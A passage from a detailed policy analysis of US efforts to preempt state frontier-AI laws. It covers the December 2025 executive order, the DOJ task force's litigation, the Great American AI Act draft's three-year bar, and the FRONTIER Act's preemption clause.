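On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it, as the lawyer Holly Fechner reported. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep pursuing preemption. In November, congressional Republicans tried to add an AI preemption provision to the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed.

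### The executive order of December 11, 2025

President Trump then issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which committed the administration to a "minimally burdensome" national policy and to action against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress enacted such a policy.

The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of onerous state laws. The list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment. The administration could try to interpret the second category broadly enough to cover the state frontier laws.

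Two funding conditions depended largely on that list. States with listed laws would lose access to BEAD money left over after networks were built, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Agencies would also consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still qualify for a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. California could have kept SB 53 on the books under such an agreement, but the contract would have had the same effect as the moratorium.

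The order directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding, within 90 days of the Commerce list, on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order did not specify what the standard would require or set a deadline for the decision.

Trump also told two advisers to draft a bill preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The draft could not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposed bill, so the task force could still sue over state laws on those subjects.

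### Why the order displaced no state law

The Supremacy Clause does not mention executive orders, which are instructions from the President to the officials who work for him. An order can override state law only if the Constitution or Congress has given the President that power, and the December order names no statute giving him power over state AI laws. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that those laws stay in effect until someone defeats them in court or Congress preempts them. The order also does not create any legal right that a private party can enforce, so a developer sued under SB 53 could not cite it as a defense.

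A federal agency's regulations can preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency. This limit is a serious problem for the FCC proceeding because the order cites no statute for the FCC, which mainly regulates telephone, broadcast and internet networks. The order does cite a statute for the Commerce list, for the broadband conditions and for a planned policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

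The FTC's policy statement was to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. A policy statement gives an agency's view and does not bind courts. Even if a court accepted the preemption theory, it would not apply to the state frontier laws, which require developers to describe their models but do not regulate the models' outputs.

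The task force's own legal grounds are also weak against these laws. It could argue that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* makes such claims hard to win. It could also argue that existing federal regulations preempt the laws, but no federal regulation covers frontier developers' safety reports.

The First Amendment may offer a better argument, since the state laws compel companies to speak. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is already testing a version of it in a lawsuit against a California law that makes developers of generative AI disclose information about their training data. The case is before the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, argued in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs more transparency about these systems. A ruling for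 xAI would give the task force a precedent to use against state requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports.

### What the task force has done

The Attorney General created the task force on January 9, 2026, one day before the deadline. Its founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), provides for members from the department's senior offices, including the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division.

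The rest of the program fell behind schedule. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Commerce had published its list on time and flagged laws in Colorado, California and New York. But Andy Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote on June 22 in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Commerce had issued neither the list nor the broadband notice, so the FCC's deadline had not started running. The FTC's statement was more than two months late. In July the administration put forward a proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the proposal singled out a Colorado law the state had already repealed.

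That law, SB 24-205, was also the target of the administration's first court action against a state AI law. It required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by systems used in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the federal government moved to join the suit about two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) claimed that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies guard against unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. It did not argue preemption, and neither part of its equal protection claim would work against a law about safety frameworks.

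According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might soon replace the law. On April 27, a magistrate judge barred enforcement of the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session.

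Jung counts this as the task force's first victory, which is generous. No judge has ruled on the constitutional claims, and the Justice Department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The practical result was still substantial, because Colorado enacted a much narrower law, SB 26-189, on May 14 (McDermott, *Colorado AI law in flux*). *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, notes that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI attacked and may leave some or all of its claims moot. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement remained suspended in October, with the new law due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

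Minnesota resisted and has so far kept its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. xAI sued over the ban in July 2026, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). On September 4 the court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, shows that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay, because it had sued nearly three months after the law passed. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment. A developer that now sought an emergency order against SB 53, in force since January, would face the same objection.

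As of early December 2026, the task force appeared not to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, while the agencies were missing their deadlines, the White House went back to Congress with its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of legislative recommendations with no legal force. According to Jung, the framework calls on Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens." *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the framework also asks for federal legislation to protect children, intellectual property and free speech.

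"Undue burdens" describes a goal that Congress would have to turn into a workable clause. If Congress copied the phrase into a statute, courts would have to decide law by law how much regulation is too much. Illinois's annual audit would be an obvious target. A developer would have more trouble showing that a 72-hour incident report is an undue burden, especially if it already tracks such incidents for its own purposes.

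Some senators prefer a less direct route to preemption. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would have a federal center develop voluntary best practices for AI. Jung believes this would let federal agencies occupy the whole field and so preempt state laws by implication. That seems unlikely, because the Supreme Court has declined to infer field preemption even from detailed mandatory rules.

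### The arguments for and against

Supporters of preemption argue that AI is an interstate business and that 50 sets of rules would slow it down while China catches up. In testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York, and objected to "Sacramento and Albany" setting policy for everyone. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier argued that muddled Commerce Clause rulings have created a false impression that the constitutional limits on states have relaxed.

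Counts of bills exaggerate the problem, because most bills never pass. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* found that many of the bills introduced in California, New York and New Jersey stall. Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI laws over five years, 43 in total, and California was not in the top ten. These tallies depend heavily on what counts as an AI law, and Faegre Drinker's *States Stay in the Driver's Seat* counted 20 in California alone.

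The complaint about conflicting rules is weak for frontier models because the three state laws are so similar. The executive order's argument about start-ups is weaker still, because most of the duties apply only to large developers. Supporters of preemption have a stronger argument when they object that one state's rules on training would in practice apply nationwide. Bullock opposed the moratorium but agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development.

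Opposition from the states crossed party lines. Forty attorneys general opposed the ten-year moratorium, according to EPIC, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it. They objected to losing the power to protect their residents when Congress had offered no protection. But Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, supported the moratorium, which may help explain why his state gave way so quickly when xAI sued.

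The executive order did little to discourage state legislators. The Associated Press reported in June that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans, and that SB 315 had passed the Illinois legislature almost unanimously. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the President's threat, saying that Illinois is "pretty independent."

Only Congress can preempt these laws wholesale, and a bill outside the budget process needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. In November 2025, Bullock calculated that Republicans would need votes from seven Democratic senators. He expected that any new moratorium would have to come with a substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance.

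## The Great American AI Act draft: a three-year bar on state laws about model development

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to supply the missing federal policy on June 4, 2026, when they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft was meant to collect comments before a bill was formally introduced. Two more members from each party backed it. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and, according to Bullock, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan, who had favored stricter oversight, wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, persuaded her to act.

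### What states would give up, and what developers would owe

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would bar states from regulating model development for three years. In return, it would impose most of the requirements that California, New York and Illinois now place on developers. Much of section 111 comes from SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The incident reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that the draft would turn into a regulator with up to $100 million a year in funding.

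Some of the federal duties are stricter than the state ones. Loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack, which fell outside California's definition. Each day of a continuing violation could cost a developer $1 million. Other federal duties are weaker. The draft exempts companies with revenue of $50 million or less, leaves out the ownership filings, and gives developers 15 days to report incidents that New York and Illinois require them to report within 72 hours.

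The largest addition is the audit. Every six months, a large developer would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed outside body that assesses whether the developer controls catastrophic risk adequately. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer complied with the law and its own framework. An IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough, which the draft defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Bullock thinks Illinois's auditors will compete to be lenient because the companies they audit choose and pay them, whereas CAISI could revoke an IVO's license. But he points out that the draft is unclear about what happens to a developer that hires an IVO, opens its records and then ignores the advice.

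These sections do not require a developer to report the size of a training run. Like the state laws, the draft uses 10^26 operations only to define a frontier model.

### The wording of section 121

Section 121 would forbid states and localities to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The 2025 moratorium would have stopped only enforcement. Because the bar covers "any" model, it would protect every company that trains one, however small, while the federal duties apply only to a handful of companies with frontier models. A state rule on how to train a model that screens job applicants could be preempted with no federal rule to replace it.

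The draft defines development as what a developer does or directs before deployment, and gives three kinds of examples:

- choosing the objectives of training or fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model);
- training a model, or otherwise substantially changing its weights;
- evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release.

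The last example describes much of what a state safety framework has to cover.

Under Section 121, deployment begins when a developer makes a model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software." The section does not mention third parties, whereas the draft's definition for the federal duties is giving a third party access. A state could therefore argue that deployment begins when a company's own staff start using a model, and that the state may still require summaries of the risks from internal use.

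The bar exempts laws "of general applicability," common-law remedies, and the enforcement role the draft gives the states. It also exempts any state law "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including laws on the "offering, or use" of products that contain one. A person harmed by a chatbot could therefore still sue for negligence, and a state could still regulate how companies sell chatbots. Disputes would arise over state laws that regulate a product but affect how companies train the model inside it.

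### Whether courts would look at text or effect

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have no direct precedent. Bullock predicts that they would apply a functional test, which looks at a state law's effect as well as its text. He bases this prediction on *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had told slaughterhouses how to treat pigs that could not walk, and had banned them from selling the meat of those pigs. Federal law barred states from adding requirements for slaughterhouse operations. California argued that its sales ban regulated something else. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." The Court reasoned that if such a ban were allowed, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed.

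Bullock applies the same logic to the draft and concludes that it would probably preempt state laws that function mainly to regulate development, as well as those that a company can realistically obey only by changing how it develops models.

A few commentators read the clause much more narrowly, as displacing only the three frontier laws and future laws like them. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, comes close to this view, adding only parts of AB 2013, a California law on training data, and some of the state's privacy regulations. The missing word is "model." Bullock often writes of laws regulating "AI development," but section 121 covers only the development of AI *models*, which the draft defines as sets of learned weights. Most state AI laws regulate products built on models, and most companies selling those products do not train models. On this reading, few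 laws would fail Bullock's functional test even if courts adopted it.

The distinction is right, but it protects fewer state laws than the reply suggests. Under section 121, anyone who fine-tunes an existing model is the developer of the resulting model. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a frontier model, so many sellers of chatbots and hiring tools would count as developers.

Bullock's precedent has limits too. The meat inspection law had no exception for sales, while the draft expressly protects state laws on "offering" a product. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, the Supreme Court gave a safety exception its ordinary meaning even though the surrounding preemption clause was broad. Still, the draft's bar would accomplish little if a state could dictate any training method by banning the offer of models trained differently. Courts might well settle between the two readings.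 They could uphold state laws about how a product behaves and strike down those that make a particular kind of training or testing a condition of release.

### Four state laws under both readings

SB 53 would lose its safety framework requirement on either reading, because a framework governs how a developer evaluates a model and decides whether to release it. The rest of the law is harder to classify. California could defend the transparency report as a rule about release, but the summaries of earlier risk assessments would be vulnerable to preemption. Reports of incidents involving a released model look safe under the exception for post-deployment activities, but reports about the theft of an unreleased model do not. The whistleblower section regulates employment.

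The sponsors seem to have expected the draft to divide state laws more clearly. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize," and lists AB 2013 separately among laws it would "preempt." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the bill makes no such distinction. A court would have only section 121 to apply, duty by duty, and its ruling might leave developers reporting the same incident to both CAISI and California. Press coverage was confused as well, with the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reporting that the draft would not override SB 315 at all.

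AB 2013, the law xAI is challenging in court, makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data. Trahan's office and Bullock expect the draft to preempt it, and the reply to Bullock accepts that parts of it are vulnerable. Yet a company can obey AB 2013 without changing how it trains a model. The draft would preempt the law only if requiring a company to describe its training counts as regulating that training. California could answer that AB 2013 regulates disclosure, and that the public reads the summary after the model is available.

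The same question would decide whether a state could require compute reports. Reporting how many operations a training run used does not change the run, but the requirement would concern only development, and section 121's stated purpose is to preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. A court would probably strike the requirement down. Developers would then have no duty to report compute, because the draft contains no federal equivalent.

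Texas's AI law, known as TRAIGA, forbids anyone to build an AI system in order to make sexual abuse images of children or unlawful deepfakes. It also forbids building one that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Bullock lists TRAIGA among the laws the draft would "almost certainly" preempt, which seems too strong. The Texas prohibitions concern systems, and the reply cites a provision that stops the attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system "that has not been deployed." A company that builds an illegal-image app on someone else's model would have little chance of invoking the federal bar. A company that fine-tunes its own model to make such images would have a better argument, since the draft's definition of development includes choosing fine-tuning objectives. Even then, the Texas law penalizes the company only after release, and the draft preserves general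 criminal laws on child sexual abuse material.

Bullock's chatbot example is Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which he says the draft might or might not preempt. The reply shows that this is a poor test case, because operators can comply using filters, instructions and account settings. The law requires them to make disclosures, respond to signs of suicidal intent and provide tools for protecting minors. It also exempts model developers from liability for violations by other companies that operate chatbots.

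A better test would be a state law against offering a chatbot whose underlying model encourages self-harm when someone removes the filters. Developers could reliably comply only by retraining the model. Under Bullock's reading, the law would probably be preempted because it effectively requires a change to training. Under the narrower reading, it would survive because it regulates what companies may offer and lets them decide how to comply. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives no firm answer on such laws and predicts that the outcome will depend on how courts characterize each requirement. The state's best defense would be the word "offering" in the exception, but the state would weaken that defense if its law specified how developers must train or test the model.

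### The day after year three

The bar, the transparency and incident duties, the audits and CAISI would all end three years after enactment. Trahan's office says the preemption sunset would force Congress to stay engaged as the technology and the case law change.

| Provision or law | Text of the draft | Likely position the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on state laws | Ends unless Congress renews it | States may regulate model development again |
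| State laws that the bar suspended | Silent on revival | Probably enforceable without a new vote |
| State laws passed after the sunset | No restriction | Valid, subject to other federal law |
| Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | End unless Congress renews them | No federal duty under the act |
| Audits by IVOs | End unless Congress renews them | No federal audit |
| CAISI | Terminates | No statutory office to receive reports |
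| Whistleblower protection | No sunset | Continues, with fewer federal AI rules to report on |

The biggest gap in the draft is that it does not say whether suspended state laws take effect again when the three-year bar ends, which one sentence could have settled. A developer might argue that a state which could not "continue in effect" its law must enact it again, but the state would have the stronger case. When Congress repealed a federal bankruptcy statute in 1878, the state insolvency laws it had suspended came back into operation, and the Supreme Court held in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) that the states did not need to reenact them. The rule in *Murphy* also supports the state, because Congress can free developers from a state law but cannot repeal it.

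It is less clear whether a state could pass a new law during the three years and delay its effect until the bar ended. The ban on "establishing" such laws suggests that it could not, though a law not yet in effect would not take federal protection away from any developer. A cautious legislature would wait until the bar ended to pass the law, so for months there might be no federal or state rule on any risk that the state's older laws did not cover.

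The provisions would take effect at different times, though they would all end together. If the President had signed the draft on January 1, 2027, it would have preempted the state laws that day, but developers would have had until January 1, 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire an IVO. CAISI would have had 180 days to open a channel for incident reports. The framework and audit duties might have applied for only two of the three years, or less if CAISI was slow to license auditors. Illinois's framework and audit requirements, also due to begin in January 2028, could not have started before 2030.

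Each section also has its own sunset clause. Congress could therefore renew the bar and let the federal duties expire, creating the regulatory vacuum that critics of the 2025 moratorium had feared. It could also keep the federal duties and let the bar expire, which would allow states to add to them. A clause ending the bar whenever the federal duties ended would have prevented the vacuum, at least until Congress changed the law.

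### The reactions

The sponsors wanted "one national standard" in place of protections that exist "only in a handful of states," according to the op-ed quoted in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Other Democrats objected within hours. The three chairs of the Democrats' House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." One of them, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states, as Jung reported.

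State lawmakers objected to the breadth of the bar. More than 200 of them, from both parties and 42 states, signed a letter to Congress, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The signers included the sponsors of the New York and Illinois frontier laws. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the lawmakers predicted that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court against laws its drafters never meant to reach. That fear is reasonable, because two careful readings of the clause differ so widely. The draft does offer a federal framework for catastrophic risk, so the letter is less fair in claiming that it offers none to replace state protections. But the draft has no substitute for state laws on discriminatory training data or on models trained with copyrighted work.

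The progressive group Demand Progress called the bar "the heart of this proposal" and the rest "wrapping" in *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition letter to congressional leaders. The draft's lack of child-safety provisions added to the opposition. Obernolte's office told The Daily Signal, for its article *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, that he wanted to protect children in separate legislation. Parents' groups would have had to accept a possible risk to state chatbot laws in exchange for a promise of that legislation.

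Supporters of preemption published complaints mostly about the federal duties, even though the bar was much narrower than the moratorium. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. Axios described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Some conservatives opposed preemption altogether. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter." Anthropic, which would have been subject to the federal duties, argued for reading preemption narrowly and resolving doubts in favor of the states.

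Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a different package that combined preemption with protections for children and creators. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded on June 8, four days after the release, that the House draft was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress.

### State laws not yet written

Bullock rates the draft's federal duties above those in any existing state law, but he judges that enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He argues that SB 53 and its counterparts were meant as foundations, and that legislators will be willing to go further as models become more capable and their risks harder to deny. State laws have also been much easier to pass than federal ones. If Congress barred the state laws and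 then failed to update its own rules, the country could be left with a framework designed for the models of 2026.

The late-2026 California proposals to slow AI development and put auditors inside the leading companies support his prediction. A requirement to let auditors oversee training would fall under section 121 on any reading. The federal IVOs would do some of the same work, but Congress, not California, would decide whether their powers were enough.

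Those proposals also show why the sponsors wanted a bar, since California's training rules would in practice apply nationwide. Bullock accepts much of this argument and warns that without federal legislation the executive branch will improvise. In June 2026, the executive branch used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The draft would also let the Commerce Department raise standards by regulation without waiting for Congress. The value of that power depends on whether the department uses it, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

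Bullock proposed a narrower exchange, in which Congress would replace state transparency, incident-reporting and audit laws for catastrophic risk with federal equivalents and leave other state AI laws alone. He thought most AI safety advocates would support the draft or stay neutral if the sponsors amended it this way. A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, included a clause much closer to that exchange.

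## The FRONTIER Act: displacing only the state duties that federal law replaces

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks after releasing their discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the draft's bar on state laws about model development. It is meant to stop states only from requiring the disclosures, audits and incident reports that developers would owe the federal government. The federal duties would still be a ceiling, but in principle no state rule would disappear without a federal one to replace it. The bill's wording only partly achieves this.

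### Three tiers of developer

Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It must publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. As in the June draft, loss of control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

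A *large* frontier developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, summarize the risks from internal use every three months, and register with Commerce, naming its owners. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks.

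A *very large* frontier developer is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period and spent at least $10 billion. Daniel Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* that roughly five companies qualify. Each must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Section 8 makes these orders the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on that ground, but it places no such limit on the states.

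### Whether "new" spares the existing state laws

Under section 9, no state or locality may "adopt or enforce" any law, regulation, order "or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all impose obligations in those areas, and whether they survive depends largely on the meaning of "new."

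If "new" refers to time, section 9 bars only obligations that states create after Congress enacts the bill. The wording favors this reading, because few people would call a duty that has applied since January 2026 new, and because the sponsors dropped the June draft's phrase "continue in effect," which clearly covered existing laws. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and describes it as taking precedence over "new state laws."

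"New" could also mean additional to what federal law requires, and the sponsors evidently wanted section 9 to cover the existing state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives all three as examples. This reading also fits the bill's purpose. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, offers a "uniform national standard," but if the state laws stayed in force, a developer that had to report to the federal government as well as three states would have more paperwork than before. However, a sponsor's summary is not law, and judges who put text before purpose could disregard it.

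The reading based on time would let states keep their existing laws but not add to them. California could keep its 15-day deadline for incident reports but could not shorten it. New York's financial services office could not use its power to add reporting requirements, and no fourth state could pass a law like the first three. Illinois's audit duty became law in 2026 but does not apply until 2028, so if Congress enacted the bill in 2027, a court would have to decide whether that duty was new.

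Under the other reading, a state could still, under *Bates*, copy the federal duties and enforce them with its own penalties. It might also argue that a duty to send it a copy of a federal report is procedural, not "substantive." Congress could remove most of this doubt by replacing "new" with a phrase courts already know, such as "in addition to or different from," and adding that the clause covers laws already in force.

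### The three subject areas

Section 9's first subject, "frontier AI risk transparency," covers what a developer must disclose, to a state or anyone else, about how it manages catastrophic risks and how its models perform in tests for those risks. It also covers disclosures about a model's characteristics, capabilities or training, but only if they relate to catastrophic risk. This condition settles some of the arguments over the June draft. AB 2013's summaries of training data have little to do with catastrophic risk, so California could probably keep requiring them. A ban on chatbots whose underlying models encourage self-harm falls outside all three subjects.

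The same condition would decide whether a state compute reporting requirement survives. Section 9 would displace a requirement that developers report the operations used in each training run if the state wanted the figure to watch for dangerous models, but the requirement should survive if the state wanted it to plan its electricity supply. Yet the bill contains no federal compute report to replace the displaced requirement. Its public registry would show which large developers had passed 10^26 operations, but not by how much. A state could still require a cloud company that trains no models to report its large customers, because section 9 protects only developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have grounds to object to such a rule, because they train models as well as rent out computing power.

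The second subject is auditing and verification of how a developer handles catastrophic risk. It includes any requirement to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model. California could not enact its lawmakers' late 2026 proposal to station auditors inside AI companies to check for such risks.

Section 9 does not expressly stop a state from limiting training itself. A state could not make a developer publish the results of a bioweapons test, but it might be able to forbid the release of a model that fails one, because a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. The developer would then argue implied preemption, as Honda did in *Geier*. It would say that Congress deliberately let Commerce suspend models only when the risk is imminent, and that a state ban upsets that choice. This argument would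 be stronger than it was for a bare reporting law, because the emergency power comes with detailed rules on evidence, hearings and expiry.

The third subject, incident reporting, has the loosest wording. It covers a developer's reports to a government about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophic risks. A state rule requiring the developer of a diagnostic model to report misdiagnoses could therefore be preempted, even though the federal reporting duty would not apply to that model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The incident wording looks like the main cause, and adding the word "catastrophic" would fix most of the problem.

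Section 9 also covers more companies than the federal duties do. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI spending over three years could be a large developer under state law but not under the bill. Federal law would not require a framework or audit from it, and no state could require either. King points out a similar gap in the strictest tier, which a research company could avoid despite spending well over $10 billion because it had no revenue yet. He wants Congress to apply the tier to any company that passes either threshold. In the meantime, section 9 would prevent states from filling the gap, and the Under Secretary could widen it by raising the thresholds.

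### What the savings clause protects

Section 9 preserves four categories of state law. The first is generally applicable law that does not "target" AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI warns that experts barely agree on what "generally applicable" means in AI preemption proposals, though it thinks a court would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable. The reference to targeting makes the category somewhat clearer. For example, a data breach law that covers every company would still apply to a developer whose model weights were stolen.

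Negligence suits also depend on this category for protection, because the sponsors left out the June draft's express exemption for common-law remedies. Courts often apply a bar on state "requirements" to lawsuits, so a developer might argue that a jury verdict against it for failing to disclose a dangerous test result creates a new disclosure obligation. The plaintiff should win that argument because negligence law does not target AI developers, but Congress could have avoided the dispute by keeping the exemption.

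The second category covers laws on how businesses and individuals use AI systems, including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws. It applies only if the law places no substantive obligation on developers concerning the development, training, evaluation or release of a model. For example, a state could require a hospital to test a diagnostic system before using it, but a law requiring the developer to run the tests would fall outside this category. Section 9 would not necessarily displace that law, because it displaces only laws in the three subject areas. Companies such as OpenAI both develop models and sell services built on them, so courts would have to decide which role a given state rule addresses.

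The third category is laws that protect minors from harms caused by AI systems, and it has no exception for duties on developers. A state could make a developer audit its chatbot for content that encourages children to harm themselves, but could not require an audit for catastrophic risk. The June draft had left child safety to separate legislation.

The last category is state governments' own purchase and use of AI. California could refuse to buy from a developer that does not give it incident reports or an independent audit. Unlike Massachusetts in *Crosby*, California would have a savings clause to rely on. But a developer that does not want government contracts could ignore the conditions.

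### Which state duties would fall

The table is based on the assumption that section 9 applies to laws already in force. If "new" refers to time, every existing duty in the table remains in effect, and section 9 preempts only New York's future rules.

| State duty | Federal counterpart | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, for large developers | Falls |
| Follow the framework | Yes, for large developers | Doubtful |
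| Publish risk assessments with each new model | Yes | Falls |
| Publish basic product information | Yes | Doubtful |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Yes, for large developers | Falls |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, with a broader definition | Falls |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Only in reports on new models | Doubtful |
| Undergo an annual audit (Illinois) | Yes, but only of compliance with the framework | Falls |
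| File ownership details (New York and Illinois) | Yes, for large developers | Doubtful, but more likely to survive |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | None | Survives |
| Follow future New York rules on catastrophic-risk reports | Some, through federal regulations | Falls |

It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would displace the state duty to *follow* a framework. Section 9 defines transparency as disclosure, but following a safety policy is conduct, so California's attorney general might still sue a developer for breaking its own commitments. The developer would answer that federal law now requires the framework, and that only the federal bill's enforcement provisions apply. This dispute matters because SB 53 has few other ways to make a developer act on what it publishes.

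The bill would require almost the same ownership information as New York and Illinois, down to the same ownership thresholds. But it might not displace the state filings, because a list of shareholders is not a description of catastrophic risk, an audit or an incident report. A developer could argue that the New York filing is a "registration" under the bill's auditing provision, because New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) makes a current filing a condition of developing or operating a frontier model in the state. New York could reply that the word appears in a provision about outside checks on catastrophic risk, while the filing identifies who owns the company. If New York won, developers would file the same facts twice and pay fees to both governments.

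The bill would leave state whistleblower protections in place but add none of its own. The sponsors removed the whistleblower section that was in the June draft. Employees could still use the federal incident channel, which accepts reports from the public, but Parshall notes that nothing in the bill would stop their employers from firing them for it. California and Illinois could continue to punish retaliation because their rules govern employment. Illinois's protection would cover less, however, because it applies to employees who disclose violations of the state's AI law, and section 9 would remove many of that law's duties.

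### No expiry date, and no delay

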